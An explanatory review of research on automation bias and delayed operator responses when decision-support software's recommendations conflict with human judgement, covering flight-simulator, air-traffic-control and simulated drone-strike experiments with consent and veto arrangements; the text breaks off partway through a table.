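# Automation bias and delayed response when an AI recommendation conflicts with the operator's judgement

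## What can happen when the machine and the operator disagree

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a classification or an action to a person, who can accept or reject it. Air traffic controllers, pilots, pathologists and soldiers work with such systems, and their use in war is growing. US Central Command has reportedly relied on one, the Maven Smart System, in the war against Iran. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that it gave senior commanders information within minutes, when the same work used to take hours or days. The person remains in charge because they can refuse a recommendation, but how much control this gives them depends on what they do when a recommendation looks wrong and they have little time to say so.

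Suppose a system in a command post marks a parked vehicle as a rocket launcher and recommends a strike. The operator has been watching the same video and thinks the vehicle is probably a water tanker. A countdown gives her twenty seconds to approve the strike, refuse it, or zoom in and keep looking. If she is still looking when the time runs out, the system will either strike or hold off, depending on what the people who configured it chose in advance.

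The machine and the operator disagree when the machine's recommendation differs from the judgement that the operator has formed, or would have formed alone. An operator who never looked at the video can therefore disagree without knowing it. Her response time runs from when the recommendation appears to when she accepts or rejects it. The timeout is when her time to answer ends, and the default action is what the system does if she has not answered by then.

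### Relying on the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking the evidence. It usually leads to one of two errors, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines much as other researchers do. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. In the command post, approving a strike on the tanker would be a commission error, and overlooking a real launcher that the software never flagged would be an omission error. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice although it is at least as good as the alternative.

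Automation bias means relying on software more than its accuracy warrants, so an operator can follow a wrong recommendation without being biased. Suppose the software is right nine times in ten and the operator, working alone, seven times in ten. If she cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, she does best to follow all of them, and she will make a commission error in one case out of ten. She shows bias if she had better evidence within reach and did not use it. Similarly, refusing good advice once does not make a person averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues (2026) point out that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but that a person without the bias is not necessarily averse and may simply be using the software well.

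### The flight experiment of 1999

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The same group had run earlier experiments on automation bias, but *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) described this one as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without the aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment, since the number of participants and the error rates match.

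The participants were 80 students, half of whom had the aid. Each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Their main job, which took most of their attention, was to keep a moving target lined up with a joystick. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events in all. For the students with the aid, a panel on the screen announced events and showed what to press. The experimenters warned these students that the panel could miss events or give faulty instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

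The panel failed on twelve events. On six, it stayed blank when a response was due, and students with the panel missed an average of 2.44 of these events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. On the other six, the panel gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Students without the panel could not receive wrong instructions from it, so there is no comparison figure for these events.

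Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that students without the aid "out-performed" those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses and students without it 83.68. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, the averages were 83.03 and 71.85. Subtracting these from the overall averages shows that on the twelve failures, students with the aid got about 5.6 right and students without it about 11.8. Students with the aid therefore gave about eleven more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. Errors in the simulation had no real consequences, so whether the gain would outweigh the loss outside a laboratory depends on how serious those six additional errors would be.

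The students underestimated the panel, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. It seems that people can underestimate a machine and still leave the work to it, since students who felt that the panel had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

The experiment leaves two questions open for the operator with the tanker on her screen. The first is whether students who followed a wrong instruction gave up a judgement of their own, since nobody asked what they thought before the instruction appeared. A student may have seen that the gauge was normal and pressed the button anyway, or may never have looked and so had no judgement to give up. Skitka recognised this problem and designed further studies, using written scenarios, to find out whether people fail to look for contrary evidence or notice it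 and discount it. The second question is whether students who didn't respond to a gauge in the red zone had missed it or noticed it too late. The gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if nobody pressed anything, so both would look much the same in the results.

In a follow-up on the same simulator, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member or printing "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference to omission or commission errors, and telling students that they must check each instruction did not reliably help. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand was the only remedy that worked. It reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but omission errors did not change.

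Professionals in this line of research did not do obviously better than students at a desktop computer. Aviation Today reported trials in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, but afterwards wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. These answers are some evidence that the pilots' own judgement conflicted with what they did, although they were collected after the event.

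### The fifth outcome

When the operator answers in time, there are four possible outcomes. She can follow correct advice, or reject wrong advice as she is there to do. She can also follow wrong advice, which is a commission error, or reject correct advice, in which case a correct action is lost. Omission errors are not included because they occur when the machine has recommended nothing. An experiment without a time limit can produce only these four outcomes.

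If the system has a timeout, the operator may also not answer before it expires. She may be rechecking the video, waiting for a colleague on the radio, or dealing with another alarm, or she may not have seen the recommendation. In each case, the system logs the same blank and takes the default action.

These blanks are plausibly more common when the recommendation is wrong. Agreeing takes a glance and a click, while an operator who doubts the recommendation goes back to the evidence, which takes time. But this is a guess about behaviour. An operator might just as well reject anything odd at once and spend the time on other things, and we would need experiments to find out which happens more often.

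### Consent, veto and the meaning of silence

What a blank leads to depends on how much the designers have left to the machine, and the usual way to describe that is a scale of ten levels from a 1978 report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reprint the scale, and the levels that matter here are the middle ones:

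- Level 4: the computer suggests one course of action, and the person has to carry it out.
- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto, and then goes ahead.
- Level 7: the computer acts, and then informs the person.

Cummings and Mitchell identify level 5 with management by consent, in which the system acts only if the operator approves, and level 6 with management by exception, in which the system acts unless the operator vetoes in time. If the operator doesn't respond, the system therefore does nothing at levels 4 and 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Almost nothing else about her job has to change between levels 5 and 6, and she can have the same recommendation, the same video and the same two buttons. At level 7 her silence makes no difference, because the action is over by the time she hears of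 it.

The step from consent to veto is easy to overlook. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, a NASA paper on software for crewed spacecraft, Proud, Hart and Mrozinski treat levels 2 to 4 as being about who makes the decision and levels 5 to 9 as being about how to execute it. This groups consent and veto together as ways of executing a decision. That may well be a sensible way to sort a spacecraft's functions, but it puts the biggest change for a slow operator within a single category.

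The same engineers give the best reason for letting a system act unless the operator vetoes it. They argue that many of the decisions on which a crew's survival depends must be made within a split second, and that a computer may be the safer choice for those. Their scale includes two kinds of timed veto, one with a window that the designers fix in advance and one with a window that varies with the situation. In air defence, for example, if a missile is approaching and the crew doesn't respond, a system that waits for consent won't intercept it, and people may die.

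The scale sets a time limit only at level 6. When the machine needs the operator's consent, the limit often comes from outside, as when the vehicle drives away or two aircraft get too close. Designers and experimenters can also set limits, and these are short. Air traffic controllers in one experiment had fifteen seconds to answer, and operators in a simulated strike mission had up to thirty seconds to veto a shot. People tend to see harmful inaction as less blameworthy than harmful action even when the results are the same, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite in the 2026 paper. An operator who hesitates to use a veto may therefore feel blameless even though her delay lets the weapon fire.

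In a hypothetical example, an operator receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. She leaves 20% of the right ones unanswered because she is busy, and 40% of the wrong ones because doubt slows her down. She approves all of the right recommendations she answers and 30% of the wrong ones she answers.

| | Right recommendations (900) | Wrong recommendations (100) |
|---|---|---|
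| Approved in time | 720 | 18 |
| Rejected in time | 0 | 42 |
| No answer | 180 | 40 |
| Carried out under consent | 720 | 18 |
| Carried out under exception | 900 | 58 |

Under management by consent, the 220 unanswered recommendations lapse, and the result is 18 wrong actions taken and 180 right actions lost. If the operator behaves in exactly the same way under management by exception, the 220 go ahead, and the result is 58 wrong actions taken and no right actions lost.

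Moving from management by consent to management by exception adds 40 wrong actions and recovers 180 right ones. This reduces total harm if one wrong action does less than 4.5 times (180 divided by 40) the harm of one lost right action. That could easily be true for resetting a gauge, but it is much harder to believe for bombing a water tanker, unless the lost right actions are also matters of life and death.

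Her hesitation over the wrong recommendations also prevents six wrong actions under consent and causes fourteen under exception. If she had been as prompt with them as with the right ones, she would have left 20 unanswered and approved 30% of the other 80, resulting in 24 wrong actions under consent and 44 under exception.

The example assumes that the operator's behaviour stays the same, but a real operator's might change. If she knows that the machine will act unless she objects, she may answer faster, or she may veto everything she doubts, in which case exception would lose some right actions too. The 30% can also vary. People make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues quote in the 2026 paper. Better software would make fewer wrong recommendations,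 but the operator might fail to stop a larger share of them.

### What a study has to measure

Counting only the approvals in this example would give 18 commission errors under either arrangement, but would miss 40 of the 58 wrong actions under the exception arrangement. To show what people do in a disagreement, a study has to record their initial judgement, the advice, their final choice and the time they took.

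The operator's initial judgement is the hardest to get. Researchers can ask for it before giving advice, as Kahn and colleagues did in a 2026 study in which people identified a target, received advice and could then reconsider. This yields a switching rate, the share of cases in which a person changes an initial answer after receiving advice. Where the answer is a number, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the estimate moves towards the advice, from 0 for no movement to 1 for full adoption. If an operator counts ten vehicles, the software reports twenty and she settles on fifteen, the weight is 0.5. But people who have just committed to an answer may cling to it, and in the command post the recommendation may well appear before the operator has made up her mind. Researchers can instead use a comparison group that works without the machine, as in the 1999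 experiment. This leaves the task undisturbed, but it shows only what people would have done on average, so it cannot show whether a particular operator gave way to the machine.

The advice has to be right in some cases and wrong in others, and the experimenter has to know which. If all of it were wrong, a participant could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Response time is the easiest result to misread, because the average usually covers only the operators who responded and leaves out those who were too slow. With a limit of fifteen seconds, an average of nine can look safe even if a third of the recommendations received no answer. A study has to count unanswered recommendations separately for right and wrong advice, and state what the system did when no answer came.

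## Air traffic controllers with fifteen seconds to answer

When two aircraft are on course to pass within five nautical miles of each other at about the same height, air traffic controllers call it a conflict. They solve it by giving one or both aircraft a new heading, height or speed. Engineers have tried for years to build software that recommends a solution, and several of these projects failed because controllers would not accept the advice.

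The European research project MUFASA studied whether controllers disliked the solutions themselves or disliked getting them from a machine. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes the project's main experiment. The researchers recorded how controllers solved conflicts by hand, and weeks later showed them some of their own solutions, presented as a computer's. This gave the researchers a record of what each controller had done alone, which the 1999 flight experiment lacked.

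### Advice copied from the controllers' own work

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Twelve guided aircraft at cruising height, three were about to finish their training for that job, and one worked in a tower. They had two and a half years' experience on average.

In the first week, the controllers worked in a simulator without advice. Each two-minute run showed a square of airspace fifty nautical miles across, with all the aircraft at the same height, so controllers could change only headings and speeds. A ring around the selected aircraft showed which headings were safe. The researchers planted one conflict in each run, among other traffic that the controllers had to direct to the right exits. They made four versions of each of the four conflicts by rotating the map and renaming the exits, so each controller solved every conflict four times without noticing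 the repetition.

The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recordings into advice. In the fourth week the same controllers came back. A beep now announced each proposed solution, and a window showed "accept" and "reject" buttons with a countdown from fifteen seconds. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own solution. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which moved the other aircraft or moved the same one differently. Both kinds kept the aircraft safely apart. The controllers believed that software had produced all the advice, and they said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

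A colleague's solution counts here as a disagreement even if the controller had not decided what to do before the beep. The researchers tried to show the advice on the screen before she acted.

The simulator ran at four times real speed, so a two-minute run covered eight minutes of flying, and during the fifteen-second countdown the aircraft moved as far as they normally would in a minute. The countdown must have run in real time, since the fastest answer came after 0.6 seconds, and a quarter of that would be too quick for anyone to press a button. Westin halved the simulator's speed in his later experiments because the faster setting might have put people under needless stress.

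### What they accepted

The sixteen controllers accepted 337 of 512 pieces of advice, or 65.8%. The description of the procedure mentions only sixteen runs per controller, which would give 256 pieces of advice. But Westin counts 256 replays of controllers' own solutions and, by implication, as many of colleagues' solutions, or 32 replays per controller. Each controller probably went through the sixteen scenarios twice, once under management by consent and once under management by exception. The statistical tests take into account that the responses came from only sixteen people.

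| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| When accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| When rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

After each run, the controllers also rated their agreement with the advice from 1 to 100. Westin converted the ratings into standard deviations above or below the average. The controllers' own solutions scored +0.23 and their colleagues' scored −0.23, so the ratings show the same preference as the button presses.

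Controllers evidently preferred their own solutions, perhaps partly because those solutions were better. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of the planted conflicts made some solutions better than others, for instance because they needed a shorter detour. Suppose twelve of the sixteen controllers turn aircraft A to the right and four turn aircraft B to the left. The twelve will then receive the unpopular solution as their colleague's advice, and the four will receive the popular one. If the popular solution is also the better one, colleagues' advice will be worse on average than the controllers' own solutions, and some controllers will have been right to reject it.

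Traffic had nearly as large an effect as the origin of the solution. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in the busier scenarios, with eight to fourteen aircraft on the screen, and 57.0% in the quieter ones, with three to eight. Westin suggests that controllers stopped evaluating too soon under pressure. Several said that the display "drove" them and that they cut short their own assessment when busy. The agreement ratings also fit this explanation, since the gap between ratings of controllers' own solutions and those of their colleagues' solutions was about half as wide in heavy traffic, though that difference was only borderline significant.

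The response times fit less well with the idea that busy controllers were simply clicking "accept", which should have taken the same time whatever the advice. In heavy traffic, they took 1.3 seconds longer over a colleague's solution than over their own, compared with 0.7 seconds longer in light traffic. This difference between heavy and light traffic was not statistically significant either, so it can't settle the question. Alternatively, busy controllers may have had more use for help, or the conflicts in the busy scenarios may have had more obvious solutions, since they were different from those in the quiet scenarios.

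### Slower to disagree

The Shannon controllers took an average of 6.9 seconds to reject advice and 4.7 seconds to accept it.

That comparison has a weakness because the controllers themselves decided what to reject. Doubt may have slowed them, or those who happened to look longer may have found more to object to. The comparison between own and colleagues' solutions is safer, because the researchers decided who saw which. Controllers took 4.9 seconds to respond to their own solutions and 5.9 seconds to respond to colleagues'. Roughly a third of that difference, calculated from the table, arises because controllers rejected colleagues' solutions more often and rejections take longer. The rest remains even when the answer was the same, as controllers took 0.6 seconds longer to accept a colleague's solution than to accept their own.

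The researchers had expected controllers to reject a colleague's solution faster than their own, because they would quickly spot and dismiss one that was very different. Instead, controllers took 7.2 seconds to reject a colleague's solution and 6.0 seconds to reject their own. Westin's explanation is that some of the controllers' own solutions no longer matched what they wanted, and that they remembered these as poor ones. It may also take time to work out what an unfamiliar solution would do.

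A larger successor experiment found the effect less reliably. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. These controllers were much more experienced, averaging 21 years in the Italian group and 16 in the Swedish. They first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later they received three kinds of advice: one fitted to their individual habits, one from a machine-learning model trained on the whole group, and one from an algorithm that looked for the best solution and ignored controllers' preferences.

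Advice type affected response time in only one of the four scenarios, two of which were run in each country. In that scenario, Swedish controllers answered advice fitted to them individually faster than advice fitted to the group. Controllers' opinions of the advice were just as mixed. In one Swedish scenario, they agreed more with the individual and group advice than with the optimised advice, but in one Italian scenario, they preferred the optimised advice to advice modelled on their own habits. The individual advice may have helped less than at Shannon because it was a rougher copy of each controller's habits, based on whatever pattern the team could find in only six solutions per person for each conflict.

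Disagreeing with the recommendation slowed the controllers at Shannon by about a second, but it didn't make many of them late, since the average rejection took less than half of the fifteen seconds allowed. Under a seven-second limit, many of those rejections would have come too late unless the controllers had hurried. Other experiments would have to test how controllers behave under a tighter limit.

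### No difference between consent and exception

The researchers planned to compare management by consent, under which unanswered advice lapsed, with management by exception, under which the simulator carried it out. They found no differences between the two and merged them before the statistical analysis, so Westin gives no separate figures.

His explanation is that the two arrangements were nearly the same in practice, because the default mattered only when controllers let the time run out, and they seldom did. The team considered making the two look more different on the screen, but decided that this would change the appearance without changing the logic, and might affect the results for reasons unrelated to who had authority.

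The finding has some value, since the controllers showed no sign of answering faster or vetoing more when the system would act if they didn't answer. But sixteen people are too few to reliably detect a modest change, and the controllers had little reason to behave differently because they could comfortably answer in time under both arrangements.

Westin says little about what happens after a timeout and does not report how many there were. The 192 acceptances and 64 rejections of controllers' own solutions add up to exactly 256, so any timeouts among them must have been counted as one or the other. It is therefore impossible to tell whether controllers ran out of time more often when they disagreed, which is the most useful thing to know about an operator with a veto.

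The advice was also never wrong, since every solution kept the aircraft apart. The experimenters had told the controllers that it would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. Nobody could commit a commission error, and a missed veto would at worst have sent an aircraft on a safe but less convenient route. The acceptance rates therefore can't show automation bias, only how willing controllers were to adopt somebody else's workable plan.

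### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Above all, Westin highlights that controllers rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions. One explanation is algorithm aversion. The controllers thought the advice came from a machine, and some may have rejected it for that reason. Another explanation is that controllers were inconsistent. A controller who turned aircraft A to the right in the first week may have preferred to turn aircraft B in the fourth.

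The main experiment limits how much aversion to machine advice can explain. The controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions but only 25% of their own. A person who refuses advice because it comes from a machine will refuse it whatever it contains, so such refusals can account for a rejection rate of at most 25%. Testing whether they account for any of it requires giving people the same advice under different labels.

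Westin gave five experienced Swedish controllers advice labelled on screen as coming from either "Human" or "Automation", although all of it came from recordings of the participants' work. The simulator ran at twice real speed, and the controllers had thirty seconds to answer. They accepted nineteen of twenty pieces of advice. The one they rejected was a controller's own solution labelled "Automation", which looks suggestive but is a single case.

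With so few rejections, the experiment could not have detected a bias even if there was one. The questionnaires show a slight preference for the human adviser. Two of the five participants were neutral on every question, but the others tended to find the human's solutions safer and closer to their own, although the two sets were identical. The label may therefore have affected their opinions without changing what they did. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so a 95% acceptance rate can include a fair amount of disagreement that a log of button presses would not show.

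It isn't clear why these controllers accepted almost all the advice when those at Shannon had rejected a third of it. The controllers in this experiment had more time, but they may not have formed their own view when the advice appeared. It came twenty seconds into the run, while in the manual runs they had first acted on the conflict after 53 seconds on average. But Westin gave nine Swedish trainees the same traffic, speed and time limit in another experiment, and they rejected more than a quarter of the advice.

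The trainees' experiment tested a third possibility, that controllers had rejected their own solutions because they did not understand them on the screen. Half the time, the trainees used the ring from Shannon, which shows safe headings at the aircraft's current speed. The rest of the time, they used a fuller diagram that shows safe combinations of heading and speed. They found the fuller diagram more cluttered but said it helped them see why the system proposed a solution. They accepted 72.2% of solutions with either display. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions in their own style and 12 of 18 others, a difference that could easily be chance.

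Some trainees took up to 21.8 seconds to answer, longer than anyone at Shannon was allowed. That time included rating their agreement, which they had to do before they could press either button, so it isn't directly comparable with the Shannon times. Still, the longest response time in a study with a limit is weak evidence of how long people would have taken without one.

The remaining possibility is inconsistency. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) examined how the same fourteen Swedish controllers had each solved one conflict four times by hand. Eleven were broadly consistent, in that each regularly steered the aircraft they picked first behind the other one, or regularly in front of it. But only six always dealt with the same single aircraft, and only three always turned the same one to the right.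 In his thesis, Westin extended the analysis to the recordings from Shannon and similarly found that controllers kept to a general approach but varied the details.

The Shannon researchers had copied exactly these details. They defined a match by which aircraft moved, whether it changed heading or speed, and in which direction, so a replay could easily differ from what the same controller would have chosen three weeks later. Westin and colleagues concluded that such variation could have produced the 25%. The later study in Italy and Sweden also suggests this, because only a few of its controllers were highly consistent, and most varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left.

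Inconsistency could explain all 64 rejections if the controllers changed their minds often enough. Suppose that a controller never rejects a solution she still prefers, and that she rejects one she no longer prefers 43% of the time, as she would a colleague's. To reach 25% overall, she must have changed her mind on about 58% of her old solutions. If she had changed her mind on only 30% of them, she would also have to reject about 17% of the solutions she still preferred, which would need another explanation.

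A figure of 58% is hard to believe unless controllers care which aircraft turns and in which direction, not just about the general approach. The figure would be lower if, as Westin suspects, they disliked their own abandoned solutions more than a colleague's. The experimenters also encouraged the controllers to look for solutions they preferred, which may have influenced the result. A direct test would check whether the controllers who varied most when working by hand also rejected their own solutions most often, but the 2015 paper does not report one.

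The evidence so far favours inconsistency over aversion as the explanation. Several groups of controllers varied in the way that inconsistency would require, while the only attempt to isolate aversion produced one rejection. Inconsistency also complicates the idea of disagreement, which assumes that an operator working alone would have reached one fixed judgement. A controller may have several acceptable solutions in mind and choose among them a little differently each time, so rejecting advice that matches last month's choice may not be an error.

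### Too early to justify, too late to help

At Shannon the software found the conflict, proposed a safe solution and sounded a beep. The controller only had to accept or reject the solution, and had little to gain by waiting. A supervisor often has a harder task, because she must first decide whether there is a problem that needs her attention.

In the 1990s, planners in the United States and Europe were proposing to let aircraft choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods studied this arrangement at the time, and in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) they call it management by exception too. Like a timed veto, it lets things go ahead unless the person acts, but it involves no countdown and no single recommendation to veto.

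The researchers invited four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to work through incidents in this future system, using drawings of a radar screen and mock pages from future rule books. In the most fully described incident, an aircraft loses its radio and stops reporting its altitude just after announcing a climb. A rush-hour stream of traffic is about to cross its path, and controllers don't know how high it is or which airport it will head for.

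One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart, but the others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and would waste airspace. Someone proposed that every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller could not have listened to them all. Taking charge of only the first few aircraft seemed safer, but the controllers realised that those behind would still be free to move, and that mixing controlled and uncontrolled aircraft could make matters worse. They could have broadcast a warning, but they had little to warn about because they did not know what the silent aircraft would do. One controller finally asked whether they had to do anything, since they didn't have "all the parameters".

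The group reached no agreement and effectively left the aircraft to resolve the situation themselves. Dekker and Woods explain this as a dilemma. A controller who intervenes early does not yet know which aircraft are in danger, so she has to restrict many of them on little evidence. If she waits until she knows, she uses up time she needs to resolve the problem. She then has to give detailed orders to a few aircraft in a hurry, and the orders may come too late to work.

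Experience may not help much, in their view. Intervening early removes the problem and any evidence that there was one, so the controller never learns whether she needed to act. This may tempt her to wait longer next time, until a close call frightens her into acting early again.

An alarm does not remove the dilemma either, because someone has to decide when it should sound. An early alarm will flag many situations that would have resolved themselves and leave the controller with the same thin evidence as before, while a late one means she takes over when the situation is already getting worse. Dekker and Woods prefer software that continuously reports how much difficulty it is having keeping the aircraft apart, so that the controller can ask questions and prepare before she has to decide. They base this proposal on experience in other fields and did not test it.

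The evidence is a discussion among six people, with no hard time limit so that they would explore as many possibilities as they could. It can't show how often real controllers would act too late, and the claim that no amount of training or experience could remove the dilemma goes well beyond it. But even without time pressure, the group ended up doing nothing because each option seemed to need information they didn't have.

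This may help explain why timeouts were so rare at Shannon. The controllers had everything they needed on the screen when the countdown began, and they knew the proposed solution was safe. An operator who is waiting for a clearer picture of a vehicle, or for a colleague to call back, has a reason to let the countdown run. If so, timeouts should be most common when operators are still waiting for decisive evidence, and they will tend to be rare in experiments where people see all the evidence at the start.

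## Simulated strike missions with a veto window

In a strike mission, unlike at Shannon, information that should stop an attack may arrive late and in a different part of the screen. In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, each participant supervised four armed drones while commanders cancelled some of the targets by text message. For a quarter of the participants, the drones would attack a cancelled target unless the operator stopped them. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the same experiment in more detail, and some of those details change how the results can be interpreted.

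### Four drones and nineteen targets

Each mission was an attack on enemy air defences. The drones took off with a workable plan for nineteen targets, flew themselves, and circled each target until its time came. There was then a ten-second window to arm the weapon, followed by a twenty-second window to fire it. If the drone had not fired by the end of the second window, it had missed its target. The operator's main job was to change the plan when something unexpected happened, such as a new target, a new threat on the route or a breakdown. The operator also had to answer commanders' questions in a chat window.

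Twelve people took part, three with each of four kinds of support.

| Group | What the software provided | Who armed and fired | If the operator did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets and times | Operator | No strike |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline | Operator | No strike |
| Active | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and advice on which targets to postpone | Operator | No strike |
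| Super-active | The timeline, with boxes for vetoing each action | System | Strike |

In the super-active group, a box appeared beside the drone's timeline up to thirty seconds before the drone armed, and another appeared before it fired. Each box named the target and counted down the seconds. The operator could use the box to stop the strike, or she could remove the target from the drone's route. Changing the route took more steps, but she could do it as soon as she read the cancellation.

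Nine of the participants were air force officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a military drone. After up to two hours' training, each participant completed two half-hour sessions. One contained seven unexpected events, and the other contained thirteen, sometimes with two or three in the same minute.

### Who destroyed the wrong targets

Cancellations arrived as a red message with a warning sound, but operators still destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy session and one in the quiet session. They had more chances to make this mistake in the busy session, nominally 36 across all twelve operators compared with 24 in the quiet session. At the quiet session's rate of one in 24, they would have destroyed one or two cancelled targets in the busy session, so the extra chances explain only a little of the increase. The difference was statistically significant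 (p = 0.034), so a gap at least this large would be unlikely if workload had no effect.

Half of the operators must have destroyed at least one cancelled target in the busy session, because the average and spread that Mitchell and colleagues report for all 24 sessions imply that one session had two wrong strikes and six had one each.

The kind of support made much less difference. In the busy session, the manual group destroyed the most cancelled targets, followed by the super-active group, with the passive and active groups tied for the fewest. Counts of three, two, one and one would fit this ranking and the published statistics. There was no statistical evidence that the kind of support mattered (p = 0.878), but with three people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

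### Does this show automation bias?

Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the super-active group became complacent and let the computer fire without checking its actions against the latest orders. They write in the discussion that this "may be a case of automation bias", but state more firmly in the abstract that these operators "exhibited evidence of automation bias".

The evidence is that the super-active group hit one more wrong target than either the passive or the active group. The manual group had the least automation and did worst, and software that fires by itself cannot explain its errors. Mitchell and colleagues observed that manual operators developed a fixed habit of scanning their displays, and suggest that this habit became so automatic that it left them prone to mistakes. They also mention the operators' heavy workload and the short time between a cancellation and the planned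 strike. Short notice would have affected the super-active group too, and could have caused its errors even if nobody relied too much on the computer.

Both accounts class all eight wrong strikes as errors of commission, because the drone did something it should not have done. But an operator in the manual, passive or active group had to arm the weapon and fire it herself, while one in the super-active group only had to let two countdowns run out. The experiment did not establish whether an operator who let them run out had missed the message, had read it and forgotten it, or was still looking for the right button. Only an operator who had read the message could have noticed a disagreement with the system.

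Three super-active operators each had five cancelled targets, so together they had fifteen strikes to stop. Mitchell and colleagues report thirteen correct cancellations, and the remaining two were the wrong strikes. Operators used a veto box for only five of the thirteen cancellations and made the other eight by taking the target off the route.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that operators who changed the route must have understood the situation well, since they did more than click on a box. They also suggest that operators were reluctant to interfere with firing, which they saw as the computer's job, but happy to change routes, which they saw as their own. A simpler explanation may be that operators who read a cancellation early had no reason to wait for a veto box and could remove the target immediately. If so, the boxes mattered mostly to operators who had not already dealt with the message,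 who were also the most likely to be busy or unaware of it.

The claim of complacency also depends on the finding that the super-active group understood the situation best and still let wrong strikes go ahead. The two accounts differ on how the researchers measured that understanding. Cummings and Mitchell say they used the answers to questions in the chat window. Mitchell and colleagues say they dropped those answers because they did not match observers' ratings, and used the ratings instead. Both accounts give the same p-values, so they are probably based on the same data.

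If those data are the ratings, the super-active group had an advantage. One of the two indicators of how well operators understood the current situation was how long drones waited at targets because the operator had not noticed them, and a drone that fires by itself will rarely wait. The high ratings may therefore partly reflect what the software did, and they aren't evidence that operators knew about the cancellations and failed to act.

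Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a system that acts unless vetoed may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even though it can improve overall performance. The super-active group had the best scores, but the scoring was lenient about wrong strikes. Operators lost 45 points for destroying a target that commanders had cancelled, and they could make that up by hitting one extra legitimate target of average value. The caution about weapons is sensible because a wrong strike can do so much harm, but two wrong strikes in a simulator are little extra evidence for it.

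### Asking for more time

The active group scored worst in the busy session. Its software highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and recommended asking commanders to postpone a target. Cummings and Mitchell report that this group scored significantly lower than all the others in that session, but Mitchell and colleagues find a significant difference only from the super-active group (p = 0.032).

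Operators in every group could request a postponement. The simulation granted each request with probability 1 − e^(−t/450), where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. The chance of approval was 12% one minute before the deadline, 49% at five minutes, and 86% at fifteen minutes. Operators did not know the formula, but their trainers had told them that early requests were more likely to succeed. Each reply took five seconds, and operators could ask again as often as they liked.

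The active group averaged about 27 requests in the busy session, compared with 11.5 per session across the whole experiment. There is some evidence that this group made more requests than the others, but the difference falls short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.065).

Mitchell and colleagues saw operators repeatedly request the same postponement until the last possible moment, when approval was very unlikely, and neglect other drones while they did so. Even an approved request could cause problems, because moving one deadline affected when the drone reached its later targets. The highlighting seems to have led operators to try to perfect the whole schedule when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes. It marked distant problems as prominently as near ones, although the distant predictions were much less reliable. Manual operators had no such warnings and asked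 for more time only when they were about to miss a deadline.

Operators asked to postpone a target because they were short of time, or expected to be, not because they had decided it was the wrong target. In the active group, they were often following the software's recommendation. Advice meant to reduce an overloaded operator's workload can therefore slow her down when she follows it. A log of missed deadlines would not distinguish this delay from one caused by doubts about the target.

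Mitchell and colleagues also tried to find out why drones were kept waiting. On average, at least one drone needed attention and was not making progress for nearly six minutes of each half-hour session. The researchers divided the delays into three kinds:

| Reason for the delay | Quiet session | Busy session |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was dealing with that drone | 32% | 17% |
| The operator was finishing with another drone first | 5% | 11% |
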